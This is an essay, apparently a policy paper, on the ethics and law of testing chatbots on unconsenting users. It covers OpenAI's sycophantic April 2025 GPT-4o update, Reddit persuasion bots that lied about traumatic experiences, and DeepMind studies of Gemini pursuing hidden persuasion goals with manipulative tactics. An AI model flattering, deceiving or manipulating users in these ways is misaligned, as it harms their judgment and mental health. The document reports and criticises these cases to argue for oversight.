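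The researchers did not claim to have anyone's consent. According to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they told the forum's moderators afterward and apologized for breaking its rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. Reddit said it would make formal legal demands. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning.

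This experiment had the institutional approval that critics said Facebook's lacked, but it was arguably worse. The bots lied about traumatic experiences to people who may have had such experiences themselves. The researchers also probably did not need to hide the experiment from their subjects. Costello and colleagues measured how well a chatbot could promote conspiracy theories among volunteers who had agreed to receive information that might be false. An experiment on volunteers is less realistic than one on an open forum, but realism is a poor reason to profile people who never agreed to take part.

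### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI prepared many versions of an update to GPT-4o, chose a handful that scored well on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day after using it.

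Before each launch, an OpenAI team also talked to the model to judge its tone. The team said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy test. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had to choose between positive test results and its experts' subjective doubts. It went with the test results and released the update on April 24 and 25.

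Many users complained immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the chatbot said the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the chatbot's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began fully withdrawing the update, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later gave a more specific explanation, that it had started to reward the model in training for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to block a launch over a model's behavior even if the A/B test results looked good.

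It also promised to let volunteers try some updates early, which suggests that the people in its A/B tests had not volunteered. It did not claim in either explanation that they had consented.

Withdrawing HH did not solve the problem, because OpenAI went back to its March version, GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. A version older than GG would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how much harm HH did, because it was available for only a few days and the newspaper had no comparison group.

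### Meyer's argument

People are often angrier about an experiment than about a change that a company imposes on everyone. Michelle Meyer considers this a mistake and calls it the "A/B illusion" in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). Suppose nobody would object if a company gave all its users version A or version B, and neither is known to be better. If the company gives each version to half of them, nobody gets anything objectionable, and it finds out which is better. Users haven't consented to this test, just as they wouldn't have consented if the company had launched one version for everyone.

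One of her examples is Pearson Education, which randomly assigned schools to versions of its teaching software with or without encouraging messages. The company drew criticism for running the test, though probably nobody would have complained if it had shown the messages to every student. Students who didn't see the messages attempted more problems than those who did.

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety steps. Some read that the director printed the steps on every doctor's badge, some that the director put them on posters, and some that the director ran an experiment comparing the two. On a 5-point scale of appropriateness, the badges scored 3.93, the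 posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

Similar results appeared in scenarios about genetic testing, self-driving cars and efforts to reduce poverty, but not in one about a basic income. Doctors and other healthcare providers reacted much like everyone else. The team analyzed written comments from four of the experiments. Among people who read about a test, 18% complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy imposed on everyone.

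*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simpler explanation, that people object to an experiment if they object to either of the policies it compares. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, a dessert containing one of these is a problem for 30%, but an experiment that might give them either dessert is a problem for 60%. One of Meyer and colleagues' scenarios fits this very well. About 19% of participants objected to each of two retirement plans, and 37% objected to an experiment comparing them. Dietvorst and colleagues reanalyzed seven of the nine scenarios and found that people rated the experiments about the same as the policy they liked least.

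The original team then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment, and reported the results in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020). On average, participants rated the experiment below their own least favorite policy in four of the five scenarios. Across the scenarios, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, while 37% ranked the experiment best. A later team concluded that aversion to experiments is neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied, in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, that that team's own direct replication had reproduced the effect perfectly.

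A sizable minority of people therefore seem to dislike experiments themselves. Meyer's argument is still sound when neither version is objectionable, no matter how many people share the intuition she criticizes. That doesn't settle whether her argument applies to an experiment with a sycophantic chatbot.

### Whether the argument covers a sycophantic chatbot

The condition that neither version is objectionable fails if a company has reason to suspect that one version harms people. Meyer accepts this in her 2018 chapter, where she writes that random assignment is normally unfair only when there is good evidence beforehand that one version has a significantly different balance of risks and benefits. Dietvorst and colleagues think the famous controversies arose because companies did something objectionable in itself. For example, the dating site OkCupid had lied to some users about how well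 they matched a potential date.

A company that deliberately made its chatbot more flattering to see how many users became delusional could not defend itself with Meyer's argument. Testing a less flattering version of an already flattering chatbot would be much easier to defend. A version that is too dangerous to test on 1% of users is certainly too dangerous to release to all of them, so people who object to the test should object at least as strongly to the release.

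Critics also point out that users cannot refuse to take part. Meyer is right that they usually can't refuse a launch either, but a launch is visible. OpenAI's users found out within days that HH was sycophantic, partly because many people had it at once and could compare its answers. Someone flattered the same way in a small hidden test has no reason to think the company is responsible, and may conclude that her ideas really are brilliant.

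Companies could reduce this problem by publishing their tests, but they have learned that doing so attracts criticism. Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) observes that the Facebook controversy would not have arisen if the company had manipulated people's emotions purely for internal purposes. After Koko was criticized, Morris told Gizmodo, "I shouldn't have tried discussing it on Twitter." Critics who want companies to be more open should criticize those that publish nothing at least as harshly as those that publish their tests.

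The most serious objection is that the company chooses what to measure. In Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, Meyer says she wants decisions to rest on evidence and not on the intuitions of whoever happens to become chief executive. At OpenAI in April 2025, however, the intuitions were right and the A/B test was misleading, because it measured whether people liked the chatbot and came back to it. Someone who is becoming convinced that a chatbot has chosen her for a mission will probably like it and come back every day, so she would have counted as a success in the test.

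*Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that technology companies' tests are much shorter than many medical trials. Tests this short could easily miss a belief that takes weeks to harden.

Meyer recognizes that a company's interests can diverge from its users'. She compares the problem to wanting a second helping of dessert while also wanting to be healthy. A test that measures how much people use a product will favor the version they use more, even if it is worse for them. A company under commercial pressure may also be slow to change what it measures. In October 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

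### Terms of service as consent

Kramer and colleagues claimed that users had consented because software sorted the posts and no researcher read them. This reasonably addresses privacy concerns, but users who let Facebook analyze their data had not thereby agreed to let it change what they saw to try to alter their moods.

Terms of service fail as consent to an experiment. Users accept them when they open an account, which may be years before anyone designs the experiment, so they cannot weigh its risks. Even if the terms mention research, many people never read them. And the only way to refuse is to give up the service, which on Facebook could mean losing touch with friends.

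A trial participant who starts sleeping badly can also ask to stop, but a user who doesn't know they are in an A/B test can't ask to leave it.

Some unannounced tests are acceptable. Google once tested 41 shades of blue to see which got the most clicks on advertisements, and asking users to consent to each shade would have protected nobody. For changes like these, a company need only say openly that it runs tests. The bioethicist Craig Klugman is more critical of studies that could do harm. In *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent*, he argues that companies could have voluntarily followed research ethics standards but chose not to, so the remaining options are for users to stop using the products or for governments to regulate them.

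Meyer thinks getting consent for each study is usually impractical when a company tests continuously and automatically. The company could instead ask users once, in a separate and plainly worded message, whether they are willing to receive experimental versions of its chatbot, and tell them that some versions might affect their judgment or mental health. It would randomly assign versions only to those who agreed, and regularly remind them that they could stop. Volunteers may differ from other users, but the two arms of the experiment would still be comparable with each other. If researchers expect a version to make people ill, they would also need to screen and monitor participants.

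### The arithmetic of scale

Large companies can answer one question that nobody else can, which is whether a change to a chatbot slightly raises the rate of a rare harm. Take OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a new version raises this by a tenth, to 0.077%. The number of people needed in each arm is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

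where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *p*₁ = 0.0007 and *p*₂ = 0.00077, *n* comes to about 2.35 million. In a week, OpenAI's software would flag about 1,645 people in the better arm and 1,810 in the worse one, or 165 extra.

The table repeats this calculation for larger increases and shows how many extra people would be flagged if the company simply launched the new version to 800 million weekly users.

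| Increase in the rate | People needed per arm | Extra people flagged per week in the worse arm | Extra people flagged per week after a launch to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,350,000 | 165 | 56,000 |
| 25% | 400,000 | 71 | 140,000 |
| 50% | 110,000 | 39 | 280,000 |
| 100% | 34,000 | 23 | 560,000 |

A rarer harm requires a larger test, but the number of extra cases hardly changes. If *r* is the relative increase (0.1 for a tenth), then for any rare harm

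extra cases in the worse arm ≈ 7.84 × (1 + 2/*r*).

For an increase of a tenth, that is 7.84 × 21, or about 165 extra cases. If the harm were 100 times rarer, the company would need about 235 million people in each arm, and the test would still produce about 165 extra cases. To detect a small increase in a rare harm by comparing two groups, a company has to let the harm happen to well over 100 additional people, whichever outcome it measures.

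These people would not all be ill, because a flag is not a diagnosis. Mistaken flags make the experiment less sensitive, so it has to put more people at risk. Suppose four in five flagged users are well, and the new version doesn't change the number of mistaken flags. If it makes 10% more people ill, total flags will rise by only 2%. Detecting that rise would take about 56 million people per arm, and about 790 extra people in the worse arm would become ill. A more accurate detector would therefore protect participants better than a larger sample would.

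The new chatbot could also change the number of flags without changing anyone's health. People may confide more strange ideas to a chatbot that welcomes them. They may keep those ideas from a blunter one or take them to a competitor's, and the company would then mistake the drop in flags for an improvement in users' health. Before trusting the count, the company would need clinicians to assess a random sample of users from both arms, including some whom the software had not flagged.

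OpenAI made its 0.07% estimate after GPT-5 had replaced the more sycophantic GPT-4o, so the rate under the older model may have been higher.

A company should not begin with a test of this size. HH's flattery was obvious to people who talked to it, and OpenAI could have measured it without exposing any users. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to the Times. A version that fails such a test should not reach users. A large comparison makes sense only for a version that has passed every smaller test and that the company would otherwise release to everyone.

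The company should be able to find enough volunteers for the test. Two arms of 2.35 million people are less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so it could run the test even if 99 in 100 people declined. The test would still expose millions of people to find out whether a few hundred of them were getting worse, which is a lot to ask. But if the company launched the same version without measuring anything, any harm would affect about 340 times as many people, and without a comparison group the company might never detect it.

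## Whether platform experiments need clinical oversight

If a university ran the month-long trial imagined earlier, an ethics board would review it and clinicians would interview the participants, but a chatbot company could test the same chatbot on a million of its own users without either. Whether that should change depends partly on what the law already requires of companies and whether clinicians could do anything useful in a test that large.

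### What the law requires now

The Common Rule normally doesn't cover an A/B test that a company pays for itself. But it leaves stricter state laws in force, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

Maryland law has applied the federal rules to all research conducted in the state since 2002, whoever pays for it, according to the office of the Maryland Attorney General. Ethics boards must show their minutes to anyone who asks, after removing confidential material, and the attorney general can ask a court to stop an unlawful study. The 2026 text, published in Counsel Stack's *Md. Code Ann., Health*, still covers "all research using a human subject".

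A test on a million randomly chosen Americans would include about 18,000 Marylanders. The company could argue that it conducted the research at its offices in another state, or that the test was not research at all. As FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2001* shows, Maryland uses the federal definition of research, which covers systematic investigations designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Facebook published its emotional contagion study in a scientific journal, so it could hardly have denied that the study was research. A company that shows its results only to its product team has a stronger argument that its test was not research, which gives companies one more reason not to publish.

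Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that it prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A psychotic episode is surely significant harm, but a regulator would also have to show that sycophancy is a prohibited technique. That would be easier if the company had increased sycophancy on purpose.

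The AI Act also requires informed consent from participants when AI is tested in real-world conditions, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't in that class, so its maker can run an A/B test in Europe without asking for consent under this requirement.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceptively, whether or not they are doing research. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. If a company secretly tested a chatbot it suspected of making people ill, the test could fit this description well, since users can't avoid a test they don't know about. But the FTC doesn't approve tests in advance, and it usually learns of a harmful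 one only after people complain. It also has little power over nonprofits, so it probably couldn't have acted against Koko.

Congress has considered stronger rules for children. The KIDS Act, which the House passed in June 2026, would prohibit market and product research on children, according to the *KIDS Act One Pager* from Rep. Guthrie's office. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it. The bill had not yet passed the Senate when the Congressional Research Service described it in *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). Even if the bill becomes law, its research ban may not cover chatbots. Congress Docket's *To prohibit market or product-focused research on children and minors*, an unofficial summary of a separate bill with the same ban, describes the ban as applying only to services used mainly for sharing user-made content.

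### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

If a chatbot counts as a medical device, US rules are much stricter. A study of its safety or effectiveness needs an ethics board's approval even without federal funding, and if the device poses a significant risk, the FDA must approve the study too.

Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. The FDA's definition of a digital mental health device, quoted on the legal news site Mondaq, covers products "intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition". A company could therefore face stricter rules for testing a safer chatbot than a more dangerous one. A version designed to prevent delusions in vulnerable users is arguably a device, while a version made more agreeable to bring users back probably isn't, because it has no medical purpose.

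A disclaimer doesn't settle whether a company's experiments need clinical oversight. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and marketed it as neither a diagnostic nor a symptom-screening tool, but Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) points out that a manufacturer's own claims about intended use are not enough to escape regulation. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) finds that people regularly use language models as mental health tools however they are labeled, and that many developers call their products wellness or companionship tools to avoid being classed as device makers. That strategy may still work, because wellness products can stay outside device regulation if, among other conditions, they avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment, according to *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, the law firm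 AGG's account of the FDA's 2026 guidance.

The FDA has not finished deciding how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August and had received hundreds of comments from patients, healthcare providers and companies by early November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports judging devices by how independently they act and how much a wrong answer matters, but asks the agency not to expand "device" beyond its legal definition. Under that approach, an ordinary chatbot would probably remain unregulated as a device even if many of its users treat it as a therapist.

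For now, a US company that tests a general-purpose chatbot on its own users seldom needs an ethics board's approval, and no general rule requires it to involve a clinician.

### Review bodies that already exist

Some organizations review risky chatbot studies anyway. Google DeepMind has an internal Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, chaired by independent academics. It supervised the nine studies that Akbulut and colleagues published in March 2026, which tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people. The studies had 10,101 participants from Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investing and health supplements.

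Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read a set of cards that favored one side. The others talked with Gemini for at least five turns while it pursued a hidden goal, such as persuading them to put more money into a risky fund. One version was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, while the other was instructed only to pursue the goal without deceiving. Participants then rated their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by investing part of a bonus payment or donating part of it to a campaign group.

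The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all invented, and the researchers stopped participants from leaving the browser window so they couldn't look the groups up. At the end, participants watched a video about what had really happened, read an explanation and had to take a quiz to check their understanding.

In the policy conversations, Gemini used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Yet the instructions often made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. Both versions were more persuasive than the cards on investing and, on most measures, on policy. On supplements they did worse, and the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing opinions less often than the cards did.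 Results in India differed significantly from those in the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

A board can't judge how dangerous a chatbot is only by counting suspicious phrases in its replies, because the count may not predict how the replies affect people. It also can't assume that a chatbot that seems fairly harmless on one subject will be harmless on another. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the subjects that still need testing, and these are the most relevant to delusions.

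The studies are good evidence that a company can put its own research through ethics review and still finish it. They are weaker evidence that an ethics committee could supervise a dangerous trial, because the team kept the possible harms small, believing that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible. The studies also used recruited volunteers, and a committee that can stop such a study may have no power over what the same company tests on its ordinary users.

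The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, approved Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking trial through its own "Responsible Research Process", and an ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute, a university department, approved it separately. This arrangement is sensible because the university committee doesn't answer to the AI Security Institute. Companies could copy it by paying a university or hospital board to review their riskiest tests. But even with two approvals, the trial reported no screening for psychosis, so companies that want clinical judgment will have to ask for it specifically.

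### Two proposals for company boards

The legal scholar Ryan Calo (2013) suggested a lighter kind of review in *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, the year before Facebook published its study. He worried that companies could use data to find when customers are weakest, such as when a dieter is most likely to give in to junk food. A company could study people this way for profit without the board approval an academic would need.

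Calo proposed that the government or the industry agree on a set of principles, and that each large company set up a small committee of employees from fields such as law and engineering. The committee would fast-track projects clearly meant to benefit customers and look harder at others, such as a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through commercials before demanding a refund. Companies that did this might avoid scandals and perhaps gain some legal protection from the FTC. Calo did not think companies should have to use academic boards, because companies have to work quickly and at large scale, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors, and critics already found university boards slow.

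He called this a thought experiment and expected companies to try to game it. Others took up the idea after the Facebook controversy, including the Future of Privacy Forum in *Beyond the Common Rule*.

Calo's committee would probably have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. It might well have fast-tracked the update because OpenAI meant it to improve ChatGPT. Its lawyers and engineers would also have struggled to recognize the psychiatric risk. The rule for deciding which chatbot updates to fast-track should depend on how the new version behaves in tests, because a company can believe that a harmful change is an improvement.

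The U.S. Senate's *DETOUR Act* would have required review. Senators first proposed it in 2019, and 9to5Mac (2019) linked its rules on psychological experiments to the backlash against Facebook. The 2023 version covered online services with more than 100 million users in a 30-day period. These services would have needed each user's express consent to behavioral experiments designed to alter or manipulate users' emotions. Agreeing to general terms of service would not have counted as consent, and children and young teenagers could not have given it. Every 90 days, companies would have had to tell affected users the general purpose of these experiments and tell the public about any meant to increase engagement or sales.

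Each company would also have had a review board with the power to reject an experiment. The board would have registered with the FTC, giving its members' names, résumés, pay and conflicts of interest. The FTC would have written rules to keep boards independent and could have exempted minor interface changes.

The bill never became law. AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct.

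The bill's disclosure rules are worth reviving, but its definition of research would suit chatbots badly. Facebook's study set out to change emotions, whereas a company testing a more agreeable chatbot could say that it was trying to improve its answers and that any effect on users' beliefs was unintended. The bill's size limit would also have exempted a companion app with 20 million users, even though they might be more attached to it than most people are to a general-purpose chatbot. And the bill did not require any board to include a clinician.

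### The case for involving clinicians

The harm researchers fear most from sycophancy is a psychiatric illness, and a product team may not recognize its early signs. Suppose a man messages a chatbot at four in the morning, for the third night running, about his new theory of gravity. He would appear on the company's dashboard as a highly engaged user, but a psychiatrist would want to know when he last slept. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the April 2025 update was slightly off, but people who notice a change in tone may not know whom it could endanger.

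According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, an FDA advisory panel considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot that offered therapy for depression and was hesitant to recommend it for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight. A chatbot that a company has made more agreeable may harm these patients more than a therapy chatbot would, and it offers them less benefit.

Somebody also has to respond when software flags a user. In the earlier example, with 2.35 million people in each arm, the software would flag about 3,455 people a week. If a clinician spent 15 minutes reading each person's conversation, the reading would take about 864 hours a week, or 22 full-time staff. If one in five of these people needed a half-hour call, the company would need about nine more. A company able to run a test that large can afford 31 clinicians. Doing the same for its whole product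 would be much harder, because reading the conversations of 560,000 flagged people a week would take about 3,500 full-time staff.

The calls are also difficult because a company may have only a user's email address. It can't phone her or find her a doctor nearby unless she gave it her details and permission before the test began. Clinical oversight therefore requires volunteers, so it can't simply be added to a secret A/B test.

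### The case against

Reviewing every experiment would be a poor use of clinicians' time. Google ran more than 10,000 a year by Meyer's count. A five-member board that spent an hour on each would put in 50,000 hours a year, the equivalent of about 28 full-time jobs. Google could afford the salaries, but the delay would be a bigger problem, since a team that wanted to reword a greeting would have to wait for a meeting. Reviewers who have approved 300 harmless changes in a row are also likely to read the next one carelessly, and could miss a dangerous one.

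Review could also make users less safe if it applied only to experiments. Under Maryland's law or the DETOUR Act, a company that compared two versions of its chatbot might need a board's approval, while one that gave everybody the new version and measured nothing would not. Some companies would skip the experiment, and nobody would learn what the change had done. This is a strong argument against rules that apply only to research, but a weaker one against review itself, because a rule could require the same review for a risky change whether the company tests it or launches it.

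Clinical oversight also risks treating ordinary life as illness. A woman who tells a chatbot that she still feels her dead brother's presence may simply be grieving. If clinicians read enough conversations like hers, they will sometimes suspect psychosis in people who are well, and the company will hold psychiatric opinions about customers who never asked for them. And clinicians have no special knowledge of most design questions, such as how long an answer should be.

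Finally, employing a psychiatrist can make a bad experiment look respectable. So the psychiatrist needs the authority to stop a test, and an outside body to complain to if the company overrules her.

These are good reasons to keep clinicians out of most product tests, but they are much less convincing when a company knows that the new version is more sycophantic or that the people in the test already show signs of illness.

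### A graded scheme

A company could sort its tests by running each new version through automated conversations before any user sees it. The table lists suggested next steps for four kinds of test.

| Test | Review | Clinical staffing | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change of tone, with no rise in measured sycophancy | Automated tests and a written record | None beyond the company's usual safety staff | One line in a quarterly list of tests |
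| A cut in sycophancy | One experienced reviewer, advised by a clinician | Clinicians who read flagged conversations in both arms | Full results within three months |
| A deliberate rise in sycophancy | A full board, mostly from outside the company, with a psychiatrist | Screening, regular interviews and same-day help | The plan beforehand and the results afterward, whatever they are |
| A rise among users already flagged | None, because the company should not run it | Clinicians to follow up anyone exposed by mistake | A prompt report of any such mistake to a regulator |

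The automated tests cost users nothing, so they can be large. If about half of a chatbot's replies are sycophantic, the smallest rise that a company has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*),

where *n* is the number of test conversations with each version. With 2,000 conversations per version this is 4.4 percentage points, and with 20,000 it is 1.4. Given what Akbulut and colleagues found about tactics and persuasion, a good score can't establish that a version is safe. It only helps the company decide how closely to examine it.

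### A change of tone

Most changes of tone, such as shorter sentences or fewer exclamation marks, do not need a board's review. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warmer chatbot moved people's view of it about 14 points out of 100 from "tool" toward "friend", and the steering that made the chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic. So even a small change should go through the automated tests. If a new tone raises sycophancy by more than a margin fixed in advance, the company should treat the rise as deliberate, even if the designers did not intend it.

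Product teams would object to an extra step, though automated tests could run overnight. Some critics of A/B testing would also object, because users still wouldn't be asked for their consent. For a change this small, a public list of tests and an opt-out setting would be a reasonable compromise.

### A cut in sycophancy

Calo's fast track suits this test well because the new version should be safer, and a long review would keep everyone on the old one. A clinician should still check the new replies beforehand, since a blunter chatbot may respond coldly to someone in despair. Clinicians should also read flagged conversations in both arms, because the company has left half of the participants on a version it considers worse. This requires participants who have agreed to take part and given contact details.

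Publishing the full results matters more for these experiments than for tests of a change in tone, because if one company finds that a less sycophantic chatbot reduces the number of people who become ill, its competitors' users could benefit too. Ideally the results would also include the effect on how much people use the product, so that outsiders can see how much usage a company gives up by making it safer.

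The company's growth team may object most strongly, because users may like the new version less and come back less often. Some users will also protest, as they did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. A few ethicists would object to having any control group.

### A deliberate rise

A company that increases sycophancy to measure the harm it does is running a challenge study and should meet the same conditions a university would. It should screen volunteers and tell them the risk, start with a low level of sycophancy, and have a data and safety monitoring board. Most members of its ethics board should have no financial tie to the company, and one should have recovered from psychosis. The ethics board could publish its minutes with trade secrets removed. Maryland law already requires boards there to provide such minutes on request.

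More often, a company will want a more agreeable chatbot because customers have complained that the current one is cold. The board should ask whether the company can make the chatbot warmer without making it agree more. If it can't, and the only expected gain is that people will use the product more, the board should refuse the experiment. The refusal has to cover the launch too, or the company could release the same version to everyone without a test.

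Companies would object strongly to giving outsiders a veto over their products, and would fear that a published finding of harm would be used against them in court. Legal protection of the kind Calo suggested could help, if it covered only companies that had followed the approved plan and reported promptly. Mehta and colleagues consider experiments that induce delusional episodes unethical, and would object that no board should approve one. Some users would complain of paternalism, since adults are free to seek out flattery. They could still choose an agreeable style in the chatbot's settings, which is different from a company assigning it to them at random.

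### A rise among users already flagged

No amount of clinical staffing would justify making a chatbot more agreeable for people who already show signs of psychosis or mania. They would gain nothing, some couldn't give valid consent, and researchers could learn about the effect from healthier people first.

A company is unlikely to openly propose testing a more sycophantic model on people with signs of psychosis or mania, but it could easily do so by accident. If a company with 800 million weekly users gives a more sycophantic version to 1% of them, it reaches 8 million people. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, about 5,600 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Before any test that raises sycophancy, a company should therefore exclude users flagged for such signs, and during the test it should move anyone newly flagged to its least sycophantic version.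 Many flagged users will be well, but they lose nothing by missing the test.

Some researchers would object that excluding flagged users leaves the most vulnerable people unstudied. Flagged users who can consent could still join tests that only lower sycophancy, with a clinician involved. Privacy advocates would have a stronger objection, since the company would need a list of customers who might be mentally ill. The company should keep that list apart from its advertising and sales data, let only the safety team see it, and delete each flag after a fixed period.

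The company's lawyers might prefer not to have a list of flagged users, because it would be evidence that the company knew who was at risk. Rules that applied only to companies that look for signs of illness would reward companies for not looking. A regulator would therefore have to require flagging, at least from any company that wants to test a more sycophantic chatbot on the public.
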